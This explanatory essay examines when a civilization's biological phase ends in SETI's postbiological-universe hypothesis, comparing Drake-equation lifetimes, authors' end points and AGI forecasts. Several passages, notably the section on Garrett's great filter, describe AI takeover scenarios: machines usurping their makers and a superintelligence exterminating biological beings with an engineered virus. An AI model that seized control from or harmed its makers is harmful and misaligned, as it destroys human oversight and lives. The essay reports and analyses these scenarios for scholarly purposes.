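# When does a biological civilization end? Human-level AI, superintelligence, loss of control and replacement as end points

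## The claim that most intelligence is artificial, and the interval it depends on

The postbiological universe is the hypothesis that most of the intelligence in the cosmos runs on machines rather than in living brains. A few astronomers, historians of science and philosophers defend it. They argue that radio and the electronic computer arrived on Earth within half a century of each other, and that thinking machines seem likely to follow soon after. If other species develop the same way, each spends a short time as intelligent animals with radio, then a very long time with machines doing most of the thinking. A civilization picked at random would therefore probably be in the machine period.

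A civilization's biological phase is the period from its first radio technology to whatever event ends it. The argument depends on that phase being short, and it is surprisingly hard to say what that event is.

### The search and the silence

The hypothesis developed within the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which uses astronomy to look for evidence of technological life elsewhere. The modern search began in April 1960, when the radio astronomer Frank Drake used a telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, to observe two nearby Sun-like stars (Gertz 2021, *The Drake Equation at 60*). Most searchers since then have listened for radio signals. Others look for technosignatures, which are any signs of technology detectable from afar, such as industrial chemicals in a planet's atmosphere or waste heat from enormous structures around a star.

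Nobody has found evidence of another civilization yet. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between this lack of evidence and the expectation that, with so many habitable planets, other civilizations ought to exist. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. But *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) argues that Fermi was doubting that interstellar travel is feasible, and that Michael Hart made the inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" in 1975.

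It is open to dispute how paradoxical the silence is. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modeled life on planets near the Sun and calculated the chance that a signal would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which anyone could have noticed it. Over a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was under 0.42. It fell below 0.06 when they assumed that planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to produce a radio-using species, as Earth did. On those estimates, silence is roughly what we should expect.

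### The Drake equation and L

In 1961 Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting about the search, and wrote down a formula for the number of civilizations that one might hope to hear from:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Milky Way whose signals we could detect now. The seven factors are:

- R, the number of suitable stars that form each year;
- fp, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
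- ne, the average number of planets in each such system with conditions fit for life;
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life actually appears;
- fi, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves;
- fc, the fraction of planets with intelligent life that go on to produce detectable technology;
- L, the average number of years for which such a civilization stays detectable.

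The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* compares the Drake equation to calculating the size of a university's student body, which equals the number of freshmen who arrive each year times the four years each one stays. The equation's first six factors give the number of new civilizations per year, and L is how long each one transmits. The guests at the 1961 meeting guessed that about one new civilization appears each year, which makes N roughly equal to L in years.

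A great deal therefore depends on L, which people have defined in different ways. Early writers often took it as the whole lifetime of a civilization. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (Voros, 2014) describes how the meaning has since shifted toward the time for which a civilization releases detectable signals. The later definition fits the equation better, because N is the number of civilizations we could find, which excludes any that no longer release such signals.

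### Three durations

A civilization can last, be detectable and stay biological for different lengths of time, and none of these lengths determines the others.

A civilization could last a very long time and still have a short L, because it could stop being detectable long before it ends. On Earth, low-power digital beams aimed at particular patches of ground have been replacing the powerful analog transmitters that sent television and radio signals toward the horizon and on into space. Voros expects little beyond radar and navigation beacons to remain noticeable from other stars.

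*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) estimates how long a civilization's technology stays detectable. Garrett assumes that our instruments can detect a technology from the moment it is strong enough to notice until it has improved a millionfold, by which time its owners are using something we would not recognize. A millionfold improvement is about twenty doublings, so the detection window lasts about twenty times the doubling time. The window is about 2,000 years if technology doubles in capability every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and only 20 if it doubles every year. The millionfold figure is a guess, but changing it has a limited effect on the estimate, since even a ten-billionfold improvement takes only 33 doublings. The assumption of steady exponential growth is less secure. Garrett also allows that old infrastructure or an automated beacon could keep a civilization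 visible for far longer.

L can exceed a civilization's lifespan too. Satellites in high orbits could remain for tens of thousands of years after their last operator died, and the industrial gas carbon tetrafluoride stays in the air for about 50,000 years, according to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026). Blanco and colleagues also simulated ten possible futures for Earth over 1,000 years, with collapses and recoveries, and found that civilization was technologically active for between 38 and 100 percent of the time. Their inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, but the point that a civilization can stop and restart its technological activity does not depend on the exact percentages. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) calls the duration of a technosignature almost entirely separable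 from the age of the civilization that produced it.

On the biological phase, Gertz usefully observes that L need not belong to a single species or civilization. Farmers kept cows after Babylon fell. *Homo erectus* is gone, but its descendants inherited its toolmaking and improved on it. Whatever *Homo sapiens* turns into, "be it biological or artificial" in Gertz's words, will probably be able to continue SETI if it wants to.

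A species might invent radio, hand everything over to machines 300 years later, and leave those machines transmitting for a million years. A distant astronomer would measure a single L of slightly more than a million years. The civilization also lasted that long if the machines count as its continuation. Its biological phase covered only the first 300 years of that period, and the signal need not show when that phase ended.

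By convention, Earth's biological phase starts in 1900, a round number close to when radio appeared. On that count, it had lasted 126 years in 2026, assuming it was not already over.

### Dick's argument

Writers had raised the idea of a machine-dominated universe since at least the 1960s, but later authors keep returning to the version by Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) defined a postbiological universe as one where most, but not all, intelligent life has moved past "flesh and blood intelligence". He added "in proportion to its longevity, L", meaning that the longer civilizations last, the larger the majority. Dick argued from three premises.

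Dick's argument rests partly on the premise that other civilizations could be extremely old. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took some five billion years to evolve on their planets, the first civilizations could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago within the Milky Way. Dick compared this with other astronomers' estimates and put the maximum age between 1.7 and 8 billion years. The 1.7-billion-year figure is a median age calculated by Ray Norris, so it understates the maximum. This error doesn't affect Dick's argument, which requires only that other civilizations could have had an enormous head start.

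A head start matters only if a civilization survives long enough to use it, so the argument assumes that a technological civilization lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer. The 100 years is how long humanity has had radio, the only data point available. For longer lifetimes, Dick reasoned from hazards. An impact severe enough to bring down civilization might come every 300,000 years, and a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs every few tens of millions. A civilization that learned to prevent such disasters, or that settled in space, might last for billions of years. Dick also thought it unduly pessimistic to suppose that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

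Much depends on this premise, which has little evidence behind it, and one can instead reason from the number of known civilizations to how long they last. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) assumed that the Milky Way has a million Earth-like planets, each of which produces one technological species during about five billion habitable years. Under these assumptions, the expected number of civilizations alive at any moment is their average lifespan in years divided by 5,000. Since we know of none but our own, they concluded that the typical lifespan is at most about 5,000 years.

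They present this as an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, and it loosens quickly. If only one such planet in a thousand produces a technological species, the same arithmetic raises the limit to five million years. And if Spahn and Teufl are right about how little we can infer from 65 years of silence, hearing nobody is weak evidence that nobody is there. So the bound does not refute Dick, but anyone who holds that civilizations are both common and long-lived must still explain why we have heard nobody. Dick offered the postbiological universe as one explanation, since machines may have little wish to talk to creatures like us.

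The remaining premise is that cultural evolution is faster than biological evolution. Human brains have not changed in capacity for about 100,000 years, while human culture has changed greatly. Dick argued that even millions of years of natural selection would produce only more advanced biology, but that culture could produce something non-biological within a few thousand years. He expected this to be AI because he held that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, a claim he called the Intelligence Principle.

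Dick acknowledged that social scientists have no accepted theory of how culture evolves, so he was extrapolating from the trends of his time. He also acknowledged assuming that a machine can be functionally equivalent to a human mind, which the philosopher John Searle, among others, had disputed. Later developments have made that assumption more plausible. Garrett, writing 22 years later, thought that AI might match human cognitive abilities before the end of the decade.

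Societies might also refuse to let machines replace them. Francis Fukuyama had argued for regulating biotechnology to preserve human nature, and replacing the species is a much bigger step than any he considered. Dick replied that such objections may lose their force over long periods. His reply has some merit, because a ban on thinking machines would have to hold indefinitely, and building them once would be enough to defeat it if nobody could undo the result. But Dick did not argue that the result would be irreversible.

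If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows by the university analogy. Students who spend one year in four as freshmen make up about a quarter of the campus. Likewise, if civilizations spend a few centuries as biological beings and millions of years as machines, nearly all of them will be machines at any given moment. Dick estimated that one in a million is still biological. The share of biological civilizations is roughly the length of the biological phase divided by the whole lifespan, including the machine phase. Although Dick wrote "L" for this lifespan, it also includes any time when a civilization exists but can't be detected.

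Researchers still build on this reasoning. In June 2025, about 25 of them met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss how one might detect post-biological minds powered by giant black holes. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the report of the meeting, restates Dick's case and describes such minds as intelligences that run on engineered rather than organic material. It also notes that the exact definition of the term is debated.

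### Four events, one word

The date at which a civilization stops being biological depends on the definition used, and there are at least four candidates for it. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Loss of control means that biological beings can no longer decide or reverse the main course of their civilization. Replacement means that non-biological minds have taken the place of biological ones by some stated measure, such as becoming the majority or the original species going extinct.

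Each of the four end points ends something different. Human-level AI ends a biological civilization's monopoly on general intelligence, superintelligence ends its lead, loss of control ends its power to govern, and replacement ends the population itself, or at least its majority. If a writer says only that the biological era "ends", without saying which of these is over, readers will tend to assume whichever seems most natural.

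The four end points do not have to arrive together. A civilization might build machines as capable as its people 150 years after its first radio, forbid anything stronger, and keep governing itself for another ten thousand years with biological people in a large majority. Its biological phase would have lasted 150 years if human-level AI ends it, but would still be going on if replacement does. Dick's paper contains a smaller version of the same ambiguity. His definition depends on a majority, but he estimated how soon the change could come by asking how long a civilization takes to design, build and launch intelligent machines.

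## Which event astronomers and philosophers have taken as the end

Writers who argue for a postbiological universe mostly agree that the biological phase is short, and "a few hundred years" is a common estimate. They agree much less about which event ends it. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute who has made the argument since the 1990s, has named several events, sometimes in the same talk.

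### Inventing a successor

Shostak's narrowest wording is in the abstract of a conference paper, *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (Shostak, 2009). He wrote that soon after a species invents technology for communication, "it develops synthetic intelligence", so searching planets where biology could thrive may mean chasing "a very short-lived prey". The event here is the invention of a thinking machine, and Shostak does not specify how capable it is or what becomes of its builders. But his conclusion depends on what becomes of them, because a search for biological beings finds nothing only if they have died out, moved away or stopped transmitting, and inventing a machine does not by itself cause any of these.

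In an interview excerpted in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots*, Shostak said that a civilization with radio is within 50 years of inventing computers, and then probably another 50 to 100 years from AI. The total is 100 to 150 years, which for Earth falls between 2000 and 2050. At that point, he added, "soft, squishy brains become an outdated model". His figures estimate when AI would begin to compete with biological brains, but not when it would replace them, since outdated models often stay in use for a long time.

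In a talk at Caltech, printed as *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* (2009), Shostak went further and predicted that humans would invent their own successors, and that the next dominant life form on Earth would be robotic. He expected desktop computers to match the processing power of a human brain by 2020, but said it didn't matter if this took until 2050 or 2100. Once AI was evolving, he said, "we can forget biology", and perhaps people would become the machines' pets. He said people might put chips in their brains to keep up, but compared this to putting an engine in a horse, when sooner or later someone would get rid of the horse and build a car.

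Shostak moved between two different outcomes as if they were one event. A biological species kept as pets survives and may be well looked after, but it is no longer in control. In the Maserati version, no biological beings are left. His remark that the date doesn't matter is reasonable only for the date of the invention, since 50 years either way makes no difference to a search among civilizations that may be billions of years old. The time between inventing a successor and disappearing could be far longer than 50 years, and he gave no estimate of it.

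Two news reports on the journal version of Shostak's paper show how easily inventing thinking machines can be confused with becoming them. Edwards (2010), in *SETI may be looking in the wrong places*, reported that civilizations are likely to invent thinking machines as their successors within a few hundred years of first broadcasting by radio. In *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), Shostak allowed the same few hundred years for a society "changing their own paradigm of sentience to artificial intelligence". A society can invent thinking machines and remain what it was, but not if it changes its own form of sentience. Shostak may have seen little need to separate the two events because he expected machines to go from matching one person's ability to exceeding all of humanity's within five years.

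Shostak came closest to putting the events in order in a talk reported by Wall (2016) in *Electronic E.T.* He noted that humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945, and said that any society with radio has "invented their successors" within a few centuries. He thought it made no difference whether Earth gets there in 2100, 2150 or 2250 (200 to 350 years after 1900). AI would then connect to people's bodies for a while, until people abandoned the "wetware" and went fully digital. Of these three steps, only the first, the invention of AI, has a date.

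### Being overtaken, usurped or upgraded

Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life* that it may take only one or two more centuries before inorganic intelligence has "overtaken or transcended" humans. Overtaking people means becoming more capable than they are, which is closest to superintelligence as an end point. "Transcended" could mean the same thing, or it could mean that people have turned into something beyond themselves. In the next sentence, Rees called human-level organic intelligence a brief interlude "before the machines take over", which suggests that machines gain control.

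One or two centuries after the 2020s is roughly 220 to 330 years after 1900. But Rees did not count from radio, and different versions of his argument imply different lengths for the period before the machines. On the SETI League's page, he measured the history of technological civilization in millennia at most. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, the same sentence has "centuries" instead. Counting from 1900 removes this problem, but without that convention, a reader who compares Rees's "brief interlude" with Shostak's few hundred years may be comparing periods that start thousands of years apart.

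Rees also wrote that a flesh-and-blood civilization may be detectable for "a few thousand years". If detectability starts with radio, this is about ten times as long as the period before machines overtake their makers. The two figures can both be right if biological people keep transmitting long after they have stopped being the cleverest minds, or if a civilization becomes detectable long before it has radio. Rees did not choose between these readings.

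Rees repeated the forecast with the astrophysicist Mario Livio in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They said forecasters disagree about when "AI dominance" will arrive, with Ray Kurzweil and a few other futurists expecting it in decades and others in centuries. They also described a detectable alien civilization as one where the dominant creatures aren't flesh and blood. Some biological creatures could still exist in such a civilization, much as in Shostak's pet scenario.

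The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Dick quotes at length, uses the strongest wording. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec foresaw a world in which cultural change has swept the human race away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". This covers both loss of control, since humans are usurped, and replacement, since they are swept away. But the date Moravec forecast was for an earlier event. He expected machines to become as complex as people within the next century, or by about 2088, and only "eventually" to become something beyond everything we know. Citing him for a usurpation within a century therefore misapplies his date for human-level complexity.

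Moravec did not regard the outcome as a tragedy, since he thought of the machines as humanity's descendants. In Kurzweil's gentler version, as Dick summarizes it, people willingly have their brains scanned and go on living as software, leaving biological intelligence behind without any hostility. By contrast, MacGowan and Ordway, whom Dick also quotes, predicted in their 1966 book that highly intelligent automata would dominate their makers. The physicist Frank Tipler accepted the idea of intelligent machines but not of a takeover. In 1994 he expected a machine at least as intelligent as a person in "about thirty-odd years", and thought that such machines could improve human lives. In his earlier argument about colonizing the galaxy, a biological species keeps control of self-reproducing probes with roughly human intelligence. If that is possible, a civilization could build human-level AI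 without losing control.

In the philosopher Susan Schneider's account, a biological civilization can end by upgrading itself, without a separate machine. Her "short window observation", as Gizmodo summarizes it, is that a society able to transmit radio signals is probably only a short step from upgrading its own biology. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015), she gave the example of Earth, where AI could eventually become smarter than people and people might begin to alter their thinking with silicon-based aids. She thought that older species had probably gone beyond human-level intelligence by changing their biological natures, a process that the original beings or their children survive.

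Schneider has not always defined "postbiological" in the same way. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) described the most sophisticated civilizations as postbiological, by which she meant forms of AI, and expected them to tend toward superintelligence. But in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay first published in 2016, she preferred "postbiological" to "artificial" because the contrast between biological and synthetic is not very sharp. She wrote that a mind that becomes superintelligent through purely biological enhancements, such as improved groups of neurons, would be postbiological, although many people wouldn't call it an AI.

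Dick defined "postbiological" by a move beyond flesh and blood, so a planet of the creatures in Schneider's example would be a biological civilization to him but a postbiological one to her. In her example, the level of intelligence is decisive and the substrate (the material in which the mind runs) is secondary, so her end point is best classed as superintelligence. She judged from "the human experience" that the transition may take only a few hundred years. Humans have not completed it, so she was extrapolating from its first steps.

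### Dick's three stages, applied to Earth

Most of these authors allow for a mixed period, and Dick gave it a length. A table in his 2003 paper divides a civilization's development into three stages by its lifetime, L, and describes what each stage means for SETI searches for electromagnetic signals, such as radio.

| L in years | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on SETI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but at a level comparable to ours; electromagnetic SETI is possible |
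| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology (cyborg) | Hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI; direct electromagnetic SETI is unlikely |

Which side of the first boundary Earth falls on depends on the starting date. Counting from 1900, Earth passed 100 years in 2000 and now belongs in the hybrid row. But Dick counted from the start of the electronic computer age, which he called almost simultaneous with radio. If the computer dates from 1945, as Shostak said, Earth reached 81 years in 2026 and will stay in the biological row until 2045. The 45-year difference is nearly half the length of Dick's first stage, though it is trivial on the scale of the galaxy.

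Neither row fits the present very well. Dick described the middle stage as a transition zone of human-machine symbiosis, with cyborgs and genetically engineered people. Some people have electronic implants, and Schneider mentions brain chips under development for memory disorders, but almost all human thinking still happens in unaltered brains. The machines that have advanced fastest are in data centers, outside the body. The table has no row for unmodified people living alongside capable, separate machines.

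This suggests that merging with machines is an optional step. A civilization could go straight from unmodified people with AI to machines without people, or it could stay as it is. That doesn't refute Dick, who wrote only that a hybrid zone "may" result and didn't predict how many cyborgs there would be in year 126. His boundaries of 100 and 1,000 years are also round numbers that he did not derive. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that a postbiological universe is possible if L exceeds "a few hundred or a few thousand years", and that biological technological civilizations are limited to a few thousand. His estimate that one civilization in a million is biological uses 1,000 years out of a billion. Dick's biological phase therefore lasts 100, 1,000 or a few thousand years in different places, and the longer figures must include the hybrids.

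### Destruction without an heir

Somebody inherits the civilization in all these accounts, but Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, has considered the possibility that nobody does. Garrett (2024) proposed in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI usually destroys its makers. A great filter is a barrier that stops nearly all life from developing into a lasting, widespread civilization, which would explain why we see none.

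Garrett described two ways this could happen. In the first, rival groups turn AI into a weapon well before it becomes superintelligent. Automated decisions might then escalate a conflict faster and further than anyone intended, ending in a nuclear war that destroys both the biological civilization and its machines. In the second, a superintelligence decides that living beings use too much energy and space, and kills them with something like an engineered virus. He doubted that merging with machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence would gain little from a partner that needs complicated maintenance, thinks slowly and decays.

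Garrett based his estimate of L on how soon advanced AI and settlements on other planets might arrive. A species living on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it. But AI might surpass human ability within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. Garrett reasoned that if an AI disaster usually comes before such a settlement, a communicating civilization lasts about 100 to 200 years. Earth's, at 126 years, is already in that range. The range rests on his judgment of two uncertain timelines, and he did not calculate how likely the disaster is.

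He calculated what such a short L would mean. The first three factors of the Drake equation multiply to about 0.1, and an optimistic value for the product of the next three is also about 0.1. N is then about 0.01 times L, which gives one or two civilizations in the Milky Way at any moment, so it would not be surprising to find no others.

The two disasters affect L differently, however. The nuclear war ends both the biological phase and the civilization, while the virus ends the biological phase but leaves a superintelligence that might go on for a very long time. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) raises the objection that a window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations but not necessarily to the machines that supersede them.

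Garrett granted that a postbiological civilization would be well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. Because astronomers see no sign of civilizations that span many stars, he concluded that such machines are very rare or nonexistent and that progress stops within a few centuries. But the lack of signs is evidence only against machines that expand and are easy to detect. Rees and Livio suggest that electronic descendants, free of natural selection, might have no urge to expand and could lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years. If they are right, Garrett's 100 to 200 years could be a good estimate of how long the biological phase lasts but a very poor estimate of L.

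### Dropping out of sight

In 2025 Garrett explained the silence without assuming that any civilization dies out. He argued that other civilizations may be common and long-lived, but that each soon moves on to technology we can't detect. Earlier writers mostly gave their intervals as round numbers, whereas Garrett used a formula. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett 2026) gives the formula in its shortest form.

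Suppose that a single number, K, measures how advanced a civilization's technology is, and that it grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ × e^(αt)

Here K₀ is the starting level, t is the time in years, and α is the growth rate per year. Our instruments can pick up technology only between two levels. Below Kmin, its signals are too weak or primitive to notice from another star. Above Kmax, it uses physical principles or media that we don't know how to observe. To find when the civilization crosses each level, set K(t) equal to that level and take natural logarithms:

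t₁ = ln(Kmin/K₀)/α and t₂ = ln(Kmax/K₀)/α

The detection window, τ, is the time between the two crossings. Subtracting t₁ from t₂ removes the starting level, which leaves:

τ = ln(Kmax/Kmin)/α

With Garrett's millionfold range, ln(Kmax/Kmin) is about 13.8. The growth rate α is ln 2, or about 0.693, divided by the time technology takes to double. Garrett took the slower doubling times from the designer Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. Garrett's own estimate is five years for an early AI era, when some technologies double in a year or two and others hardly improve.

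| Doubling time | α per year | Detection window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 13.8/0.007, or about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 0.028 | 13.8/0.028, or about 500 years |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 13.8/0.14, or about 100 years |
| About 8 months | 1 | 13.8/1, or about 14 years |

Garrett associates the last row with postbiological civilizations driven by superintelligence, and rounds the window to under 20 years.

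The formula treats α as constant, and Garrett calls the result a first approximation based on the average rate. If growth speeds up, the window is the total time that the roughly 20 doublings take. A civilization that doubled every 25 years for its first detectable century would complete four doublings. If AI then cut the doubling time to five years, the other 16 would take 80 years, giving a window of 180 years, more than half of it from the early, slow growth.

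Garrett gives several reasons why detection windows could be longer. Growth must eventually reach physical limits on energy use and computation, and communication delays limit how well a very large distributed mind could coordinate. A society might restrict some technologies for safety, choose to stop growing, or have to start again after a disaster. An advanced civilization that wanted attention could build better beacons, and these would stay visible after its everyday communications had disappeared. Enormous structures around stars could remain detectable for millions of years. Garrett also notes that a search is most likely to find slow-growing civilizations, because their windows are longer.

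None of this depends on what the civilization's members are made of. K measures technology and α measures how fast it improves, and people with ordinary brains can take a technology from Kmin to Kmax. If the doubling time is 25 years, they would do it in five centuries without building a thinking machine. Garrett's 2025 paper lists shifting to technologies we can't detect and moving minds into machines as separate ways a civilization could "go dark".

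Earth has already partly gone through this change. Garrett dates the era of powerful analog transmitters, whose narrowband signals SETI has traditionally looked for, to about 1930–1990. The engineers who ended this roughly 60-year period of easily recognizable broadcasting were all human.

A detection window can also reopen, whereas a biological phase presumably can't resume once everyone is dead or digital. Garrett defines τ by what is detectable "by us, now", so it depends on our telescopes as well as on the civilization. Simulations he cites indicate that a sufficiently advanced observer could detect the combined emissions of Earth's mobile networks and radar, so for that observer Earth's window is still open. If we built such a receiver, we would extend the windows of distant civilizations even though nothing about them had changed.

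Garrett's 2024 and 2025 papers both use 100 to 200 years for the last term of the Drake equation and get one or two civilizations, but the results mean different things. The 2024 paper gets so few because the others have died, whereas the 2025 paper counts only the civilizations that we can detect, and there may be many more.

About twenty years earlier, Ćirković's *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* had combined both possibilities in one definition. His "communication window" opens when a civilization develops the necessary technology and closes when it either goes extinct or becomes so advanced that our methods can't reach it. He used ξ for the window's share of the civilization's lifetime and replaced L in the Drake equation with ξL. For a civilization that lasts a million years and has a 500-year window, ξ is 0.0005, and the equation should use 500 instead of a million.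 Ćirković expected ξ to be below 1, perhaps far below, but he didn't calculate a value. Carl Sagan had already suggested in 1973 that a civilization 1,000 years ahead of us might be out of reach.

### The wordings side by side

Where an author's words fit more than one event, the third column gives each of them.

| Author | Wording | Event dated | Interval given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shostak, 2009 abstract | "develops synthetic intelligence" | Invention of AI, level unstated | "Shortly" after communication technology |
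| Shostak, in Gizmodo | "inventing AI" | Human-level AI | 100 to 150 years after radio |
| Shostak, in *ET machines sought by astronomer* | "changing their own paradigm of sentience" | Replacement | At most a few hundred years after the technology for contact |
| Shostak, in *Electronic E.T.* | "invented their successors" | Invention of AI; abandoning bodies comes later | A few centuries after radio; none for abandoning bodies |
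| Schneider, in Gizmodo | "short window observation" | Upgraded biology | A short step after radio, with no figure |
| Schneider, in Nautilus | "from biological to postbiological" | Superintelligence, in any substrate | A few hundred years |
| Rees | "overtaken or transcended" | Superintelligence, possibly replacement | One or two more centuries from now |
| Moravec, quoted by Dick | "usurped by its own artificial progeny" | Loss of control and replacement | None; machines as complex as people within a century of 1988 |
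| Dick | "postbiological" | Replacement, by majority | Over 1,000 years, after a hybrid stage from 100 |
| Garrett, 2024 | AI as a "great filter" | Destruction of the makers, with or without a surviving AI | 100 to 200 years |
| Garrett, 2025 and 2026 | "detection window" | Becoming undetectable | About 2,000, 500, 100 or under 20 years, depending on growth |
| Ćirković | "communication window" | Extinction or becoming unreachable | None; a fraction ξ of L |

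## Human-level AI as the end point

People have tried harder to predict the date of human-level AI than any of the other three end points. Shostak estimated that it arrives 100 to 150 years after radio, and thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about when it will come. The answers depend heavily on the definition. Some researchers think that human-level AI had arrived by 2023, while one set of forecasts puts a version of it in 2116. Counted from 1900, the biological phase lasts 123 years if it ends at the earlier date and 216 if it ends at the later one.

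### Which tasks, and which people

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that Legg's wording doesn't specify which tasks or which people, and later definitions differ mainly on these two points.

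*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on psychological tests. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The division follows a theory that psychologists derived from over a century of human test results. Under this definition, a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

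GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience. A high total can hide a gap like this. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. Full marks require mastery of everything on the list, which is a stricter standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, since most graduates would lose points somewhere.

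Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind preferred a scale to a single threshold. They rate a system by the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso AGI" reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so they would compare a machine's English prose only with that of people fluent in English.

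The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its competitors one level below Competent AGI, which requires performance at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults. The paper described Competent AGI as the best match for many existing definitions of AGI. It matched the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to Virtuoso AGI, which requires the 99th percentile. Two people who announce the arrival of AGI can therefore mean different levels of performance.

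A scale helps track progress, but anyone who needs a date still has to pick a level, and may have to pick a degree of generality too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten cognitive faculties in their framework from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten.

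A machine that is "human-level" by even the lower of these bars would be more of an all-rounder than most people, who fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, a person would have a one in two chance of beating the median on each, and so a one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of beating it on all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one person in 11 would beat the median on all ten.

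### Every task or every occupation

The best-known forecasts come from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they asked about human-level performance in two ways, each with a different group of respondents.

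One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group of 774 people estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible rather than what society would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both definitions require more than matching human performance.

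Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task, and in 2116 for every occupation. These dates need not match the middle answer among respondents, though writers often call them medians.

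The 69-year gap is hard to explain by what researchers believe about AI. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and making incisions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all of the surgeon's tasks, and the same goes for any other job. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents put it much later, as did those in the earlier rounds, with gaps of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. The two groups of respondents came from the same pool of researchers, so it is unlikely that one group was just more optimistic about AI.

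This makes the gap look like a framing effect, in which people answer differently because of how the question is worded. But Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, and they call it a framing effect only insofar as both questions refer to the same event. Someone who thinks a job is more than the sum of its tasks might think the questions refer to different events.

The two groups were also prepared differently for their questions. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated, most often a computing or mathematical one. Thinking of difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint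 of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have estimated when society would adopt the machines despite being told not to.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and the second group's in 34 years.

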